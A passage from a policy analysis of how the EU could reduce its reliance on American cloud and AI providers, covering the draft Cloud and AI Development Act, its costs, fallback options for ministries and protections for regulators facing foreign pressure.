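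In this invented example, a coercer values a concession at 5 billion euros, and each of four partners could impose costs of 2 billion on it. None can deter the coercer alone, but together they could cost it 8 billion. The coercer will still go ahead if it thinks the chance of a joint response is below 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. It could make a joint response less likely by offering one partner an exemption, so the pact's credibility would depend on the member most tempted to accept.

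In an AI dispute with the United States, governments would be strongly tempted not to defend each other. The EU, Japan and South Korea together control the most advanced lithography machines, much of the other chipmaking equipment and most high-bandwidth memory, all of which American AI companies need. But all three also need American processors, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. A government that defended another country's AI law would put these at risk.

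Malmström favours a slower approach, with the EU agreeing rules on subsidies and digital trade with members of the trans-Pacific trade pact, including Japan, Canada and Britain. The EU can start coordinating its responses without a treaty. Article 7 of the ACI already requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with countries under similar pressure, including on how to respond, as long as this does not unduly delay the EU's own procedure.

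## Reducing dependence and protecting regulators

A threat to cut off a ministry's cloud service has little force if the ministry can switch to another supplier the same day. Such defences lower *H*, the harm that follows a refusal, and they work even if the coercer does not fear retaliation. But most are slow to build, and many replace one foreign supplier while leaving another further down the supply chain.

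### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a draft law published on 3 June 2026, is the EU's main attempt to rely less on foreign cloud companies. Three non-EU providers control over 70% of the European market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission published the draft nine days before Washington's order on Anthropic's models, although the title of Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* presents it as a response to American restrictions.

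Under the draft, public bodies would normally have to buy cloud services that meet one of four "assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria. The expected shares in the table come from Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The Commission based these shares on discussions with only three public authorities.

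| Level | Main requirements | Can an American provider qualify? | Expected share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company established in the EU; equipment and data stay there | Generally yes | 70% |
| 2 | Staff in the EU; proof that a foreign state can't read the data or interrupt the service | Yes, if an auditor accepts the proof | 20% |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | Very difficult at present | 9% |
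| 4 | No foreign control at all, including over the software | No | 1% |

The levels cover software but not hardware. Even a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia's processors, so an American licence rule could stop it from growing.

To gain approval for level 3, a country must open its own market to European providers and have no measures that force providers to interrupt a service or that hold back their most advanced technology. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said American companies would find level 3 very difficult because of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The order on Anthropic's models is probably another obstacle. But the Commission would decide on approval with a committee of member states, so Washington could demand approval in tariff talks.

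The Act would take time to protect anyone. Governments would have a year after it takes effect to decide which activities need level 2 or higher, and up to 12 months after that to move them. If the Act took effect in January 2028, the last activities would move by around the start of 2030. Public bodies could also claim an exception if no adequate approved service existed, if a recent tender had failed, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

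The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. On 11 November the two members of Parliament in charge of it, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented their draft changes. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they fear "sovereignty washing", in which a provider gets a label its service doesn't deserve, and want accredited auditors to apply common standards. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* adds that they would replace national decisions on the levels with a single EU list. They would also make private operators in sectors such as energy and health assess their most critical activities.

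Some critics think the draft does too little. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) for the think tank Open Future, finds the draft more likely to preserve the status quo than to help an open European alternative grow. The Commission's figures support this view, because 70% of public-sector uses would need only level 1, which the large American providers can generally meet already.

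American companies object to the cost. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* describes a study by the think tank ECIPE that puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. Private companies would bear up to €80 billion of the total, but that figure depends largely on the EU extending the rules beyond public bodies. The draft lets the Commission extend them to critical sectors, but the extension is not automatic.

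The Commission's estimates are much lower. ITPro puts the upper figure at €18 billion, while Agence Europe reports €820 million to €4.4 billion for moving systems and setting up a shared public cloud. The two figures probably count different things. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) says most of the costs are temporary and several of the benefits recur. The Commission expects public bodies to save €21–61 billion over ten years, but a significant share of that would come from buying together. That share isn't a benefit of independence, because public bodies could also save it by buying American services together.

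### Computing centres, spare parts and open models

The other ways of reducing dependence differ greatly in cost and speed.

| Defence | Cost | Time to build | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More independent cloud for a large ministry | €16.6–18.6 million over five years, by the Commission's estimate | Around 2030 under the draft Act | Foreign chips |
| Public computing centre, such as Germany's JUPITER | About €500 million, including some years of operation | About two years from contract to opening | Roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips and their replacements |
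| Second supplier of rare earths, as in Japan | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Over ten years to cut China's share of imports from about 90% to 60% | China's heavy rare earths |
| Spare processors for two years | About 10% of the original purchase, in the example below | Months | The next generation of chips |
| Open-weight model on local servers | €400,000 a year, in the ministry example below | Weeks to months | Chips, and the developer's next version |

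A public computing centre keeps working when a foreign cloud company withdraws, but European centres are small compared with the leading private ones. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a call for "AI gigafactories" intended to raise €20 billion in public and private money, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). That sum would pay for less than half a gigawatt at the Gulf's price of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, while the Abu Dhabi campus may eventually have five gigawatts. Mayer Brown also notes that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for its most advanced chips.

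The EU also seems less certain what the centres are for. The Commission announced them in February 2025 to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. *Cloud*, an article in the German publication Digital-Magazin, reports that by September 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was saying Europe could get the most value from such technology without developing it. If Europe concentrates on applying other countries' models, it will need less money for training but will still depend on foreign developers for the best models.

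Stockpiling is a quicker defence because it needs no new industry. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 processors and 5% of them fail each year. It needs 1,000 spares to run for two years without deliveries, which adds 10% to the original purchase. The spares lose value as better chips appear, and they don't let the centre expand. China's memory makers have also stockpiled machines, but these still need foreign maintenance.

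A government can also run an *open-weight model*, one that anyone may download, on its own servers. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, so a European ministry worried about American pressure may end up using one. The Chinese government could not switch it off, but the ministry would have to check it for hidden flaws and biased answers. The developer could also stop publishing new versions, which would leave the ministry with an ageing model.

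### What American "sovereign clouds" change

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell European versions of their clouds that are meant to reduce the risk of a foreign government reading customers' data or stopping the service. Amazon's, for example, stores data only in Europe and keeps it separate from the company's other regions.

Storing data in Europe does little to prevent the first danger. *Cloud* reports that a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry found the CLOUD Act can also apply to data in EU data centres. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, although he said this had never happened.

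Encryption helps more, because if only the customer holds the keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. However, an AI model has to work on readable text, so the data must be decrypted while the model runs. Some processors can hide their memory from the cloud operator, but the customer must then trust the chip's designer, which is usually American.

Encryption keys can't keep a service running, but local staff can help, because they can operate the servers without head office and may refuse an order that breaks European law. However, the American parent company still owns the subsidiary and writes the software, so the US government could ban updates.

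Legal promises can give customers some time. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to store copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost the case. The customer would depend on a judge acting quickly, and the partners would need engineers who had already practised running the code. French joint arrangements offer more protection. S3NS, owned by the defence company Thales, runs Google's technology, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Neither has an American parent company that can give it orders, but both still need updates from Google or Microsoft.

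Level 2 of the draft Act requires American-owned providers to show that foreign control can't force them to apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise. They may be unable to do so, because an American parent company can't lawfully promise to disobey its own government. Auditors who read the rule strictly will exclude most American providers, but if they accept contracts and organisation charts as proof, the complaint about sovereignty washing will be justified. A better test would be to disconnect the European service from its parent company for a month and record what stops working.

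### A ministry that relies on one model

In this invented example, a benefits ministry receives 20,000 letters each working day. A hosted American model reads them, looks up the rules and drafts replies, which staff check before sending. Without the model, staff can answer only 4,000 letters a day.

When a ministry loses access to a provider's AI model, its requests immediately start returning errors. Its case files and payment system are safe because it keeps them on its own servers, but it loses its customised version of the model, which exists only on the provider's machines. If the provider's software built the ministry's search index, the ministry has to build a new one, because different models turn text into different sets of numbers. The ministry can use its old instructions with another model, but it will not know how many replies are wrong until staff have tested them.

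The order of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline for 12 working days. At 16,000 letters a day, an outage of that length would leave the ministry with 192,000 unanswered letters. If it could then answer 5,000 more letters a day than it received, it would need almost eight working weeks to catch up.

Now suppose the ministry has an open-weight model ready on its own servers. The model is weaker and can handle only 15,000 letters a day, and switching to it takes one day. The backlog is 16,000 letters on that day and 1,000 on each of the next 11, or 27,000 in total. Staff can clear that in six days. The yearly cost is:

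- €150,000 for two servers, which cost €600,000 and last four years
- €50,000 for power, space and repairs
- €150,000 for engineers
- €50,000 for a set of test letters and four practice switches a year

The fallback costs €400,000 a year and prevents a backlog of 165,000 letters per outage. If each letter would take ten minutes of overtime at €36 an hour, that saves €990,000. Counting only overtime, the fallback is worth buying only if the chance of such an outage is above about 40% a year.

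A standby contract with a second hosted provider, tested just as often, might cost €100,000 a year and would be worthwhile if the chance of a cutoff were about 10%. But if both providers are American, a single order could cut off both. The more expensive fallback makes sense where late payments would leave people without rent money, or where a foreign government might use the service as leverage. It protects only one service, but it costs much less than moving a whole ministry to a more independent cloud, which the Commission estimates at around €3.5 million a year.

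Practice switches uncover problems before an emergency. A ministry that has only written a plan may discover during an outage that the test letters are out of date or that the one engineer who understood the system has left.

### Protecting the people who regulate

A second supplier does not help an official who loses her visa, bank card or job. Most protections for regulators are older than AI rules, so the evidence about them comes largely from other fields.

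A fixed term makes it harder to dismiss a regulator over an unwelcome decision, but it may not stop a government that is ready to fight in court. EU privacy law gives members of national data protection authorities terms of at least four years and limits the grounds for removing them. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early. The EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that this was illegal, but by then he had been out of office for more than two years, and he did not return. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the US Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for specific causes.

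The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, is more exposed because it is part of the Commission. An official with an open case against an American developer works for the same institution as the people negotiating lower steel tariffs. A separate agency would put some distance between the official and the negotiators, but it would have less influence in a dispute with a large company.

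Supervision fees can protect a regulator from budget cuts by ministers, but they also give the companies it supervises another way to attack it. Under the DSA, the largest platforms cover the Commission's costs of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set it because the Commission had set the method for calculating it in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year to let the Commission correct the mistake.

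Public records make pressure easier to prove. The EU's lobbying register made it possible to estimate how much the digital industry spends on lobbying, but it doesn't cover foreign diplomats, so a private demand from an embassy may not appear in any public record. In the American cases over the visa policy and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, judges relied heavily on what officials had written. A regulator that logged each foreign demand, with its date and any threatened penalty, could provide similar evidence for a case under the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It may be sensible to delay publishing the log for a year or so, because immediate publication might make a quiet settlement impossible.

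Registers of foreign agents are less reliable. The United States has had one since 1938, Australia since 2018 and Britain since 2025. Spies don't register, but prosecutors can often prove failure to register more easily than espionage. In 2024 an Australian parliamentary committee found serious flaws in the country's scheme. Governments can also use such laws against critics, and in 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against Hungary's rules on foreign-funded civil society groups. A register is safer if it covers only people who act on a foreign government's instructions, not everyone who receives foreign money.

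Counter-intelligence services can help small regulators that have no security staff. Britain's MI5, for example, has run a campaign since 2021 to warn officials and researchers about fake recruiters on professional networking sites. There is no public measure of how many approaches the campaign has stopped, but briefings cost little and the staff of an AI testing institute are an obvious target.

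The most urgent problem for officials under sanctions is money. When the International Criminal Court expected American sanctions in early 2025, it paid its staff three months in advance. This gave them some savings but did not keep judges from losing their cards and accounts. An employer could also guarantee legal fees and arrange accounts at banks with little American business. Such help is affordable because sanctions affect few people. Providing €200,000 a year for each of the 17 people listed by October 2026 would cost €3.4 million a year, though it would not restore anyone's right to enter the United States.

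Courts have given the strongest protection so far, but mainly to people and companies with American ties. They suspended the visa policy almost seven months after the bans on the five Europeans, and gave Anthropic a partial victory. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the ICC sanctions order against two American human rights advocates who had worked with the ICC. The ruling let them resume their work but left the sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor in place. A European AI regulator would also need help from European courts and banks.

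### The case against independence

Building a second system means paying for two when the first usually works. A hospital that leaves a large American cloud for a small European one may get fewer tools and slower security fixes every year, in exchange for protection against a cut-off that may never come. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) warns that the rules may lead public bodies to put off moving to the cloud until governments have decided which levels those bodies need.

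Another objection is that the draft is protectionist. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Its supporters have given them some grounds for this. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament want the Act to help Europe's technology industry compete globally as well as to increase control over essential technologies. The draft would also give bidders credit, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120, for using European research and hardware, even if these do nothing to prevent a cut-off.

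CCIA Europe wants technical safeguards instead of tests of ownership and nationality. That is reasonable for preventing access to data, since encryption works whoever owns the provider. It is less convincing for preventing cut-offs, because Washington can order a European service to stop if its owner is American. But even a justified rule could provoke a Section 301 investigation, so the Act might bring new tariffs before it improves anyone's security.

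The most serious objection to reducing Europe's dependence on American technology is that, although Europe would have less to fear from a cut-off, Washington would also have less to lose by ordering one. Europe spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy that Inside Global Tech quotes. American companies would lose much of that money in a long cut-off, so they have a strong reason to argue against one in Washington.

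In the model of threat and assurance, the two effects can cancel out. In the invented example of the AI law, halving the harm to 5 billion euros means the threat can force a government to drop laws worth up to 1.5 billion, down from 3 billion. But if *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.7 because the coercer now has less to lose, the limit returns to (0.7 − 0.1) × 5 billion, or 3 billion.

Europe is far from that point, since only about a tenth of public-sector uses would need level 3 or 4 and most private customers could keep their American suppliers. A government can also keep buying American services while maintaining a tested fallback. This reduces the harm from a cut-off and leaves American companies with most of the revenue they would want to protect.
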